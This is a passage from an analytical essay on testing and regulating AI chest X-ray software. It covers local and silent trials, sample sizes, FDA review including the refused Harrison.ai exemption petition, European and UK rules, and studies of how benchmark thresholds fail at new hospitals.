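Defenders of this view can reply that each hospital should test the model on its own patients and repeat the tests. This saves the argument by narrowing its conclusion. A good trial justifies using a particular model at a particular hospital, which must test it again when it buys a new machine or changes its practice. The advantage is that a hospital where the model does well can keep using it despite poor results elsewhere. But the evidence becomes much more expensive than it is for a drug, since every hospital has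 to collect its own.

Holm raises a different objection, which local testing doesn't answer. He argues that when a patient and a doctor choose a treatment together, they need to know why the software prefers one option, and a good test record doesn't tell them. He accepts that tested accuracy may be enough for other decisions. Reading a chest X-ray is probably closer to those, because a radiologist who receives a flag can look for the collapsed lung on the film and discuss it with the patient, though this isn't possible for films that the software clears by itself.

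### What the tests would involve

External validation comes first. In the passage that Holm quotes, Ghassemi and her co-authors ask for it in "as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". But Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include any external validation.

A model that performs well elsewhere may not perform well on a hospital's own films. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) tried an inexpensive local test at a community hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. One model they tested, from an outside developer, was meant to move abnormal films to the front of the queue. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%. The researchers assembled 410 films. They chose 250 at random and the rest to expose weaknesses, including poor-quality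 images and films with urgent findings.

Sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure, and specificity was 10.5 points below. For the 40 films with critical findings, sensitivity fell short by 43 points (confidence interval 27 to 60). Although the test was designed around results, the researchers also used a step from the audit by having an expert review the errors, which included a missed pneumomediastinum (air that has leaked into the middle of the chest).

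The next stage is a silent trial, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) define in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* as running the software inside the hospital's own systems without letting it affect patient care. Each new chest film would go to both the radiologist and the software, which would save its scores to a file that no clinician could open. Researchers would later compare the scores with the radiologists' reports or with a panel's reading of the same films.

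A silent trial can uncover problems unrelated to the network. Grote mentions a hospital in Thailand where poor lighting made many eye photographs unusable for a model that had outperformed specialists during its development. Nobody could have discovered the lighting problem by studying the model or testing it on good photographs.

Silent trials are still uncommon, and researchers run them in different ways. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent trials that met their criteria, but no formal guidelines for running one. According to mivision, McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidance, hopes silent trials will become mandatory for hospitals adopting AI.

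The hospital can use the same data to set its threshold. Suppose the silent trial has collected 139 films with a pneumothorax, and the hospital wants to catch at least 95% of cases. Staff rank the 139 films by score and set the threshold at the 133rd highest score. They then count how many films without a pneumothorax also reach that score, and decide whether the radiologists can cope with that many false alarms. Since they chose the threshold to suit those 139 films, they need new films to check how well it works.

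None of this shows whether patients benefit, because no clinician has seen the output. To find that out, London wants prospective trials that compare the software with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. For example, a hospital could use the software to sort the worklist in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long patients with a pneumothorax wait for treatment between those weeks and the rest.

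Such a trial is the best answer to people who insist on inspection. A detector that mainly recognised chest drains would hardly shorten the wait for treatment, since patients with drains are already being treated. The trial would expose this weakness even if nobody had thought of drains. It would not reveal the cause, though, and could easily miss a harm that affects very few patients.

### How many films a hospital needs

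A hospital can estimate sensitivity only from films that show the finding. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance $d$ on either side of the estimate, the approximate number of such films is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times Se\,(1-Se)}{d^2}$$

where $Se$ is the expected sensitivity. With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 139. If the finding occurs in 2% of films, the hospital must collect about 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 films. With an expected sensitivity of 80%, it would need 246 positive films and about 12,300 films in all.

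The site in the Mississauga study takes about 40,000 films a year. At that rate, the time needed depends heavily on how common the finding is:

| Share of films with the finding | Films needed | Time at 40,000 films a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,950 | 9 weeks |
| 0.5% | 27,800 | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 139,000 | 3.5 years |
| 0.01% | 1,390,000 | 35 years |

Nine weeks is manageable, but a margin of five points is not very precise. A result of 90% would mean the model misses between 5 and 15 of every 100 cases. A hospital that wanted to show that sensitivity was above 85% would need more films. If the model's true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital would need 304 positive cases to have an 80% chance of showing this, according to a table by Sanayei and colleagues. At 2% prevalence, that means 15,200 films.

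Testing subgroups also increases the number of films needed. If 41% of pneumothorax cases have no drain, as the detector's figures in the previous section imply, the hospital needs about 17,000 films to estimate sensitivity among those patients alone, again assuming it is near 90%. Someone also has to establish the correct answer for every film, including those that both the software and the radiologist cleared. Otherwise the hospital won't know about the cases both missed.

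Local testing on consecutive patients is impractical for rare diseases. A single test on a finding that appears in one film in a thousand would take three and a half years, and the X-ray machines or the software might well change in that time. Hospitals can search their archives for old cases, but they will find only those that a radiologist recognised, which are probably the easier ones. They can also pool cases with other hospitals, but the result is then an average that may not apply to any one of them, which is the problem local testing was meant to avoid.

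If a disease appears in one film in 10,000, a hospital with 40,000 films a year sees about four cases. Even if the model caught all four, its true sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

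## What regulators require before sale, and the case for earlier release with monitoring

Regulators decide how much of this testing a maker must finish before it can sell its software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that reads X-rays as a medical device. It asks mainly for test results, along with a few things similar to what supporters of inspection want. A third group wants makers to prove less before sale and monitor their software more closely afterwards. In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which offers imaging software in more than 40 countries, asked the FDA to adopt a version of this approach. The agency refused in April 2026.

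### How software reaches the US market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, as the FDA explains in a Federal Register notice (2025). Class I devices need only general controls. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or surveillance after sale, and Class III devices need full approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices have been in Class II.

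The maker of a Class II device usually has to submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The device can't be sold until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The agency compares what the two devices are for, how they work and how they performed in tests. The predicate need not contain any AI, as long as the AI in the new device doesn't raise different questions about safety or effectiveness than the predicate does.

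As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices across all of medicine, most of them through this route. Chest X-ray products are only part of that total. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, counts at least 255 radiology devices cleared in 2025.

Substantial equivalence is a relative standard. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, gives an invented example of software that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". The new software has a sensitivity of 87% and its predicate 82%, so the example describes the two as similar, with the new one performing better. Such a comparison means little if the two figures come from different groups of patients. It also doesn't show whether using either device is better for patients than using no device.

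The FDA divides software that helps radiologists find or assess disease into four types, each with one or more product codes that mark finer distinctions.

| Type | What it does | Product codes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas on the film that may be abnormal | MYN |
| Diagnosis | Scores an area the reader has picked out, for example as suspicious for cancer | POK |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | QBS, QDQ |
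| Triage | Alerts staff to films with a suspected finding so that someone reads them sooner | QAS, QFM |

One network could fit more than one of these rows, because the device type depends on what the maker says the software is for. A pneumothorax model that draws a box on the film is a detection device. If the same model only reorders the worklist, it is a triage device, and the maker needs different evidence.

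### Standalone tests, reader studies and planned changes

In a standalone test, the maker runs the software on a set of films and compares its outputs with the correct answers. In a reader study, radiologists read the same films with and without the software, and the maker checks whether they did better with it. The FDA says in the draft that reader studies are typically the main evidence for imaging software that helps a person decide.

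The two tests can give quite different results, because the software's standalone score doesn't determine how well radiologists will do with it. Suppose that, of 100 pneumothoraces, radiologists working alone find 85 and the software alone finds 90. If the software finds the same 85 and five more, radiologists who accept all its correct flags will find 90. If it finds all 15 that they miss, they will find 100. But they may reject some correct flags, and they may also drop findings of their own because the software didn't mark them, in which case the total could fall below 85.

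Reader studies cost more because every reader reads each film twice, which comes to 7,200 readings for 15 radiologists and 240 films. But both kinds of study are output testing, because they only compare answers with a reference standard.

A cleared device is supposed to stay much as it was when the maker tested it, and changing it often means another 510(k). In 2022 Congress let makers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the maker describes which changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The maker of a pneumothorax detector might plan to retrain it each year on films from new bedside machines, and commit to releasing the new version only if accuracy on a sealed test set has not fallen. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025,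 which the law firm Ballard Spahr summarises in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

### The January 2025 draft guidance

The draft guidance that contains the Disease X example is the FDA's fullest account of what it wants in an application for an AI device, though even a final version would only make recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said in spring 2026 that the centre planned to issue a final version, but none appears to have followed. The FDA has put the draft on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents it will publish if resources allow.

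The FDA defines transparency as giving people information about a device's design and performance that they can understand and act on. This does not require anyone to be able to follow the network's calculation. Labelling should state what data the maker used to train and test the model, how well it performed, and its known limitations, such as a training set with few examples of a rare form of the disease. The FDA adds that disclosing a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

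The agency asks the maker for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, including the architecture, the loss function, the training data and how the maker chose its thresholds. A hospital's auditors would not see most of this, because the public summary leaves out trade secrets.

The FDA also warns that models can learn shortcuts. In its example, some photographs of skin cancer include a ruler, which a model could learn to treat as a sign of cancer. Like DeGrave and colleagues, the agency warns that test images can share the flaw and so hide it. Its main remedy is to use test films that represent the software's intended patients and are independent of the training films, for example because they come from different hospitals.

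Makers should also report results by subgroup. The FDA lists sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and "other relevant confounding factors". Chest drains could come under that last heading, but only if somebody thinks to include them. A subgroup doesn't need enough patients for a statistically firm result unless the maker claims something specific about it. If a test set has 41 pneumothoraces without a drain and the software catches 32 of them, its sensitivity in that group is 78%, with a confidence interval from about 65% to 91%. Even if the maker reports this correctly, readers can't tell whether the weakness is mild or dangerous.

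The FDA wants confidence intervals around every measure of performance, which show how precisely the maker has measured the average. To assess how far a single output can be trusted, it suggests repeating the measurement on the same patient to see how much the output varies. The public summary should describe the statistical confidence of the model's predictions "as applicable". A detector could give the same wrong answer every time, though, so the variation in its outputs is a weak guide to when it is likely to be wrong.

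A model card is a short, structured summary of all this, with headings for intended use, performance, known biases or failure modes, and gaps in the data. The FDA recommends model cards but doesn't require them. In its completed example, the Disease X software has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83% in its main test. The card also gives these results as 168 true alarms and 136 false ones per 1,000 patients, assuming that 20% have the disease. A hospital where only 2% have it can use the same rates to estimate about 17 true alarms and 167 false ones.

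The FDA's view of explanation tools is closer to that of heatmap critics than to the view that doctors need them. The agency says these tools can raise users' confidence but could "significantly mislead" them if poorly designed, so a maker that includes one should test it on the intended users.

| What the FDA recommends | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy with confidence intervals | Output testing |
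| Reader studies | Output testing of radiologist and software together |
| Results by subgroup, hospital and equipment | Output testing, which can expose a shortcut if the maker picks the right subgroup |
| Repeated measurements on the same patient | Output testing |
| Statistical confidence of predictions, where applicable | Inspection of how sure the model is |
| Description of the model and its training data | Inspection of the design and the data |
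| Tests of any heatmap shown to users | Inspection of the explanation, and only if the maker includes one |
| Model card | Optional disclosure of the results |

None of these items requires a developer to find out what the finished model relies on. A developer could follow them all without ever erasing a chest drain from an X-ray to see whether the model's score drops. An FDA reviewer who knows the training data might well ask about drains, but that depends on the reviewer.

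Monitoring after sale is the other gap. The FDA accepts that an AI device's performance may get worse after release, and that testing before sale may not fully control this risk. All makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but for most 510(k) devices the agency doesn't generally require the application to include a plan for monitoring accuracy.

### Harrison.ai's petition

The FDA may exempt a type of Class II device from the 510(k) requirement if it decides the submission isn't needed to assure safety and effectiveness. Anyone with an interest can petition for an exemption. Harrison.ai asked for a partial exemption covering all four types of software in the first table.

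Under its proposal, a maker that already had one clearance could release further products without a new 510(k). A triage product would require an earlier triage clearance, and a product of any of the other three types would require an earlier clearance in any one of those three. A company with a cleared pneumothorax detector could therefore have released a product for rib fractures, or even for mammograms, without the FDA reviewing its tests first. In return, the maker would have to monitor performance after sale, let hospitals export the software's results, build the instructions into the software, and sell only to sites with a training programme for that device. Users would have to be qualified to read the images on their own. All existing special controls and quality rules would still apply.

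Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post it published after the refusal, that patients lose out while they wait. A radiologist checks a film for anything abnormal, and the company says its software does something similar by checking for more than 100 findings at once. Its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. The company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033, and says that in rural areas nobody may read a chest X-ray taken at night until much later. For some of those patients, a delay could mean a doctor finds a cancer too late to treat it.

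Rare findings are another argument for earlier release with monitoring. For a finding that appears in one film in 10,000, the local test described earlier would take a single hospital 35 years. A thousand such hospitals would together see 4,000 cases a year, and could collect the 139 needed for the test in about two weeks. If each of a hundred findings needs a large test before sale, the rarest may never get one. Monitoring across many hospitals may be the only practical way to learn how well the software handles them.

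Whether earlier release helps patients overall depends on how quickly monitoring finds a faulty product. Suppose that review takes $T$ months and would stop every faulty product, that a share $q$ of products are faulty, that a sound product helps $g$ patients a month and a faulty one harms $h$, and that monitoring takes $m$ months to find a fault and get the product withdrawn. Earlier release then does more good than harm if

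$$(1-q)\,g\,T > q\,h\,m$$

If review takes 12 months, one product in five is faulty, and $h$ equals $g$, early release does more good than harm as long as monitoring finds faults within 48 months. If a faulty product harms ten patients for every one that a sound product helps, the limit drops to just under five months. These numbers are invented, but they show why the case for early release depends on effective monitoring, and why it is stronger when the software does a lot of good.

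Harrison.ai offers little evidence on that last point. It says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, a fraction of what is routine in Europe, Britain and the Asia-Pacific region. That difference in use doesn't show that patients in those places live longer or get treated sooner because of the software. The company also has a commercial interest in a shorter route to market.

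### Why the FDA said no

The FDA had 180 days from receiving the petition to respond, after which the law would have treated the petition as granted. It refused the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026.

When considering an exemption, the agency generally weighs four factors: whether the device type has a history of false claims or inherent risks, whether what makes it safe and effective is well understood, whether users would easily notice a change that could cause harm, and whether changes would leave the device in the same class. Harrison.ai argued that its products met the third criterion because a radiologist looks at the film anyway and would notice the software's errors.

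The FDA rejected this. Carey reports that the agency pointed out that nobody may know the true answer for an individual patient until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. Its example was mammography, where a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Some chest X-ray findings have the same problem. A faint nodule may need a CT scan or a biopsy to identify, while a collapsed lung is usually easier to confirm. The FDA's reply is therefore stronger for findings that are harder to confirm. Experiments on whether radiologists notice the software's errors are directly relevant to it.

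The FDA said that an earlier clearance may not show that a maker is proficient in the processes used to develop even the cleared device, let alone the next one. Marking a suspicious area and scoring an area that the reader has chosen are different tasks that need different data and tests. The petition would also have let each maker judge its own product's risks and design a monitoring plan to match, with no mechanism for the FDA to evaluate that plan.

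According to the letter, the FDA reviewed all the submissions it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put every one on hold. Carey reports that the reasons for each hold included deficiencies in the maker's performance testing or its results, and that many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai describes the same passage slightly differently, as covering all submissions filed, with testing problems in most cases.

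The FDA and Harrison.ai draw opposite conclusions from the figure on holds. The FDA sees the holds as evidence that experienced makers still submit inadequate tests, while Harrison.ai says a standard that every applicant fails at first needs "a closer look". The figure can't show who is right because it doesn't cover what happened after the holds. If most makers only had to explain their statistics better, the holds delayed patients' access to the software for little benefit. But the review served its purpose if some makers found that their software missed too much disease and fixed it. The FDA could help by publishing how often a hold led to a change in the software or its permitted use.

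The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans to get some of what was requested in the petition. Harrison.ai answers that these plans don't address its main complaint, the amount of evidence needed to bring a product that detects many findings to market in the first place. It now wants the agency to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies and to give more weight to data from other countries.

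### What radiologists' organisations told the FDA

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), urged the FDA to decline it. Its main concern was that radiology software can fail silently, missing a finding or leaving an urgent film at the bottom of the list with no obvious sign of a fault. It also argued that a maker's success with one product does not guarantee success with the next, since a good mammogram model is little evidence that a lung nodule model will work. Because surveillance after sale is still underdeveloped, the society argued, removing the review would leave almost no independent check on the software.

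The RSNA did concede that requiring many models to stay "locked" after clearance can increase the risk to patients, because patients and machines change while the models don't. It would make change control plans compulsory, with stronger safeguards. It also wants makers to publish a history of every version, and radiologists to be able to report problems directly to the FDA.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither backed nor opposed the petition outright. It passed on its members' concerns and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition. Some members feared that the work of checking software would move from makers and the FDA to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it. A large teaching hospital might manage the checks, but a small practice would have to rely on the maker's claims. The college also warned that a company could get a simple product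 cleared only to qualify for the exemption, then release something much more ambitious. To prevent this, it proposed that the earlier clearance should be for the same type of device, a similar technology and a related use, so that clearance of a chest X-ray product would not qualify a chest CT product for the exemption.

Its most important recommendation was a national registry. Makers could sell exempted software only to sites that agreed to send in performance data, and the registry would compare each site with the rest of the country. The college runs a registry of this kind, Assess-AI, and so has an interest in the idea, but early release seems unlikely to be safe without something similar. The FDA's existing database depends on people reporting problems, and a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the correct finding in the patient's report without notifying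 anyone of the error.

Even a registry would have trouble detecting the errors that matter most. The cheapest way to run one is to compare the software's output with the radiologist's final report. Suppose the software flags 80 of 100 real cases of a finding. The radiologists accept all 80 and spot half of the 20 it missed, so their reports contain 90 cases and omit the 10 that both missed. Measured against those reports, the software's sensitivity is 80 out of 90, or 89%, but its true sensitivity is 80%. The measured figure rises as radiologists rely more on the software, because they catch fewer of its misses. To find the cases that both missed, a registry would need later scans, biopsies or a second reading of some films.

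The college also suggested that reader studies may matter less if only qualified radiologists use the software, since they can already interpret the image without it. Harrison.ai welcomes the same change. The suggestion fits poorly with the FDA's finding that users can't be relied on to spot errors. If the FDA is right, how radiologists behave with the software is one of the most important things to test.

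### Software that drafts reports

Vision-language models that draft reports don't fit easily into the four device types. Evaluators can measure a 14-finding detector's sensitivity for each finding, but a draft report can mention or omit anything, or describe a change since an earlier film that never existed.

In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designations to report-drafting products from two companies, Cognita and Aidoc. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. Under guidance from January 2026, software that only summarises findings a radiologist has already made may not need review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance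 Refresh*, but software that analyses the image itself is still considered a device.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. According to the FDA's press release (2026), the paper outlines a possible way of testing these devices, called competency assessment, that borrows from how doctors are trained and assessed. The software would first take benchmark tests away from patients. A second stage, clinical confirmation, would check that it performs as intended in practice. For a chest X-ray product, this could mean testing on a large set of films with known answers, followed by a period in which radiologists correct and score its drafts.

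This is a form of output testing. People who would judge a model by its results will welcome the comparison with doctors, since nobody examines a trainee radiologist's brain before letting her report films. But examiners do ask trainees to explain their reasoning, and they would probably fail one who had learned to diagnose pneumothorax from the chest drain used to treat it.

The paper also proposes rating risk on two axes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) summarises as how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct and sign would rank lower on the first axis than software that reports normal films alone. The FDA describes several options for monitoring devices after sale in proportion to their risk. If such monitoring worked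 well, the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale, which is the exchange Harrison.ai wanted. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the two axes but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA's paper changes no rules; it is a request for comments, which were due by 19 October 2026.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses the maker's evidence and quality system. The maker must also have a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices of this kind. Makers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep logs, give users enough information to interpret the output, and design the software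 so that a person can oversee it. These duties are a little closer to inspection than US practice is, though a maker could probably comply without establishing what its model relies on. In July 2026 an amending law postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Great Britain has separate device regulations, which grew out of older EU law, and it still accepts many devices with European certification. In June 2025, it tightened its rules on surveillance after sale. The MHRA is testing ways to regulate AI through its AI Airlock programme, the source of the workshops mentioned earlier. British and American regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

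### Five questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a patient harmed by bad software against one harmed by waiting for good software. Much of it, however, turns on five questions that researchers can study:

1. **Do benchmark scores predict performance at a new hospital?** If they do, a maker can test its software once and sell it widely. If they don't, each hospital needs its own tests, and a clearance based on other hospitals' films is worth less.
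2. **Do correct answers come from signs of disease?** Inspection has little to find if models mostly respond to the lung and the heart. If they often respond to drains or to the type of X-ray machine, a good average may hide the patients they fail.
3. **Do models recognise abnormalities they were not trained on?** If they don't, people who rely on test results have to hope that a model at least signals doubt when it meets something new.
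4. **Do inspection methods find a model's faults?** A requirement to inspect would delay useful software for nothing if heatmaps and similar tools miss the faults or report ones that don't exist.
5. **Do radiologists catch the model's errors?** Harrison.ai's petition assumed that they do, and the FDA refused it partly because the agency thinks they can't be counted on to.

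## Whether benchmark scores predict performance at a new hospital

Benchmark scores only partly predict performance at a new hospital. Models that rank films well at one hospital mostly rank them fairly well at another, so their AUROC stays fairly high. The share of disease they catch at a fixed threshold is much less stable, and in one test it fell almost to zero. Products already on sale also miss more disease than a high AUROC would suggest. A hospital can often regain sensitivity by setting its own threshold, but this usually causes more false alarms, and some products don't let hospitals change the threshold.

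### How a good score can mislead

AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold is well placed. Suppose a hospital X-rays eight patients, four of whom have oedema, and its software reports oedema whenever the score is above 0.5. A second hospital's machine produces slightly different images of the same patients, which lowers every score by 0.30.

| Patient | Oedema | Score at the first hospital | Score at the second |
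|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | Yes | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| C | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| D | Yes | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| E | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| F | No | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| G | No | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| H | No | 0.35 | 0.05 |

There are 16 ways to pair a patient who has oedema with one who doesn't. At both hospitals the model orders every pair correctly except the pair D and E, so its AUROC is 0.94 at each. But sensitivity falls from four out of four at the first hospital to one out of four at the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 at the second hospital would fully reverse this drop. In real shifts, some scores move more than others, so the ranking gets worse too.

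A positive predictive value measured on a benchmark may not hold at a new hospital either, because prevalence differs so much. In Xu and colleagues' datasets, fluid around the lung appears in 2.9% of PadChest films and 57% of a set of bedside films from Aachen, Germany.

Hospitals also use different labels. Radiologists in Aachen grade congestion, the build-up of blood in the lung's vessels that can lead to oedema. Xu and colleagues had to count congestion as oedema to compare these films with others, so a model that correctly distinguished the two would be marked wrong on films that showed only congestion.

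Test films may resemble the training films too closely to show how a model would perform at a new hospital. The researchers in the same study tested one model, DenseNet, on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest, which were all part of the pool of public collections used to train it. PadChest has no official test split, so some of the PadChest test films may have been in DenseNet's training data. Models can also pick up features peculiar to their training hospitals, as Zech and colleagues found in 2018 when they studied pneumonia detection.

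A high average score can hide poor performance on a particular finding. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system that its developers tested on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Its mean sensitivity was 82%, but its sensitivity for atelectasis was 67%.

### A benchmark across six countries

Xu and colleagues have run the broadest test of this question so far. They scored 10 published models on 466,135 X-rays in 12 datasets from the United States, Spain, Vietnam, China, Japan and Germany. Seven datasets were public benchmarks. The other five came from hospital archives and contained 385,559 X-rays that none of the models had seen. Three of the models were ordinary classifiers and five were vision-language models. The other two were CheXagent, which answers questions in words, and a classifier built on its image encoder. The researchers left CheXagent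 out of the main comparison because it gives only yes or no, so they couldn't set a threshold for it.

For the other nine, they set a separate threshold for each finding in each dataset to give 95% sensitivity. They averaged the results over datasets for each finding, then over findings, so that findings labelled in many datasets didn't dominate. The two best models, MAVL and MedKLIP, had an average specificity of 0.37, with confidence intervals from about 0.30 to 0.44. Their positive predictive values were 0.18 and 0.19.

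Most models did worse on the hospital films than on the public benchmarks. Specificity was 0.15 lower for DenseNet, 0.13 lower for MAVL and 0.09 lower for MedKLIP, which had the highest specificity on the hospital films, at about 0.33. DenseNet's earlier exposure to the public collections may explain part of its drop. The hospitals also labelled a different mix of findings than the public datasets did, so some of the gap may come from harder tasks rather than unfamiliar films.

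Specificity depended more on the type of finding than on the source of the films. Averaged over the nine models, it was 0.34 for diffuse findings such as oedema, which change a large part of the image, and 0.15 for focal ones such as nodules and fractures. The three leading models had a specificity of about 0.21 on focal findings. Random scores would give 0.05, since a threshold that flags 95% of diseased films would also flag 95% of the rest.

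To see what these figures mean in practice, take 1,000 films of which 100 show the finding. At 95% sensitivity, the software catches 95 of them and misses five. What happens to the other 900 depends on its specificity:

| | Specificity | Correctly cleared | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average over all datasets | 0.37 | 333 | 567 |
| Best average on hospital films | 0.33 | 297 | 603 |
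| Leading models on focal findings | 0.21 | 189 | 711 |

In the first row, the software flags 662 films, of which 95, or 14%, have the finding. Using the software to sort a worklist would help little, because two-thirds of the films would move to the top. It would also do little for a hospital that wanted to stop reading normal films, because five of the 338 films it clears show the finding and a radiologist would still have to read the other 662.

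The models ranked differently from place to place. In Spain, ResNet, an ordinary classifier, did best with a specificity of 0.48, while MAVL, the best model overall, came fourth with 0.40.

X-Raydar, which British researchers trained on films from six hospitals, had a specificity of 0.05 to 0.07 for focal, regional and diffuse findings alike, about what random scores would give. This looks more like a problem with the test than with the model. X-Raydar uses its own list of 37 findings, and Xu and colleagues had to translate its outputs into their vocabulary. A poor translation is at least as likely to explain the result as a published model being unable to tell diseased films from healthy ones.

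The study has other limits. It was retrospective, and it tested research models, the newest from 2024, not the products hospitals buy. The labels for the largest Chinese cohort came from routine reports without a second reading. Some findings were very rare, with oedema in only five of the 1,201 films from Nagoya. Catching 95% of five cases means catching all five, so one unusual film could determine the model's specificity for oedema at Nagoya.

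The researchers also gave the models an advantage by choosing each threshold on the same films they used to measure specificity, whereas a hospital has to choose one before its patients arrive. The figures therefore describe performance after ideal local tuning and don't measure how well the models would perform with a threshold chosen elsewhere.

### Thresholds that don't travel

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a study mainly about heatmaps. They trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 dataset. For each finding, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on NIH films. They then applied both networks, with the thresholds unchanged, to 720 films from Stanford and 3,000 from two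 hospitals in Hanoi.

At Stanford the DenseNet still ranked films reasonably well. Its average AUROC over eight findings was 0.824, compared with 0.857 for the same findings at the NIH. But its sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, so it detected one of 121 cases. The vision transformer detected none. The DenseNet's sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136, although its AUROC was above 0.82 for both oedema and an enlarged heart.

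The much higher rate of oedema at Stanford can't explain the fall in sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on the films that show the finding. The network must have given Stanford's oedema cases lower scores. Nobody knows exactly why, but the films and their labels differed between the two sites. Most of the Stanford films with a recorded view were taken from the front, as bedside films are, compared with 38% at the NIH. The Stanford labels also came from a panel of radiologists, who may have counted milder cases than those mentioned in the NIH's reports.

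The thresholds were already a poor choice for screening at the NIH, where they missed more than half of the oedema cases. Even a modest drop in scores could push most of the rest below the cutoff. A threshold set to catch 95% of cases at the NIH would probably have lost less sensitivity.

In Hanoi, by contrast, both networks scored higher than at the NIH. Averaged over ten findings, the DenseNet's AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 and the transformer's from 0.817 to 0.886. Chapagai and colleagues think that Hanoi's cleaner labels are part of the reason. If they are right, the NIH scores understated how well both networks rank films. Some sensitivities also rose. The transformer detected 70% of atelectasis cases at Stanford, up from 50% at the NIH. A hospital therefore can't predict its own results by subtracting a few points from the published figures, because it doesn't know which findings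 will get worse.

The Thai developers attribute their system's low sensitivity for atelectasis to the threshold. At the 13 hospitals, the system had an AUROC of 0.983 for atelectasis but caught only 79 of 118 cases (67%). With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 58% to 75%, but even 75% is poor for a model that almost always ranks films with atelectasis above films without it.

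*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of vision-language models for tuberculosis screening, tests whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on other datasets. The researchers take the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of cases in the first dataset and apply it unchanged to the others. The threshold passes if sensitivity is still at least 95%. A model that flagged nearly every film would also pass, so a fair test must also report specificity, as the researchers insist.

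### Products already on sale

Commercial products might do better than research models, since their makers have more data and must satisfy regulators. In 2023 a Danish team led by Plesner tested products from four companies, which Diagnostic Imaging lists as Annalise.ai, Milvue, Oxipit and Siemens Healthineers. The X-rays came from 2,040 consecutive adults at four hospitals. Two thoracic radiologists determined the correct answers, with a third settling disagreements, and could consult each patient's earlier and later scans.

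For pneumothorax, the four products had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97, but their sensitivities ranged from 63% to 90%. For fluid around the lung, AUROCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 and sensitivities from 62% to 95%. Buyers comparing AUROCs would have thought these products were nearly interchangeable.

The products also did worse on complicated films. Their specificity for airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, fell from 85–96% on films with at most one finding to 27–69% on films with four or more. A benchmark made up mostly of healthy people and single diseases would be a poor guide to how the products perform on a hospital's sickest patients. The products produced more false positives than the radiologists' original reports. In RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, Plesner concludes that AI is good at identifying normal films but "should not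 be autonomous for making diagnoses".

Newer tests show similar differences between products. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two unnamed products on 1,707 films at a university hospital in Ankara. Every patient had also had a CT scan within two weeks, or within two days for findings that change quickly. Radiologists used the CT to confirm each abnormality, then counted it only if they could also see it on the X-ray. These are the results per patient, at the thresholds the makers had set:

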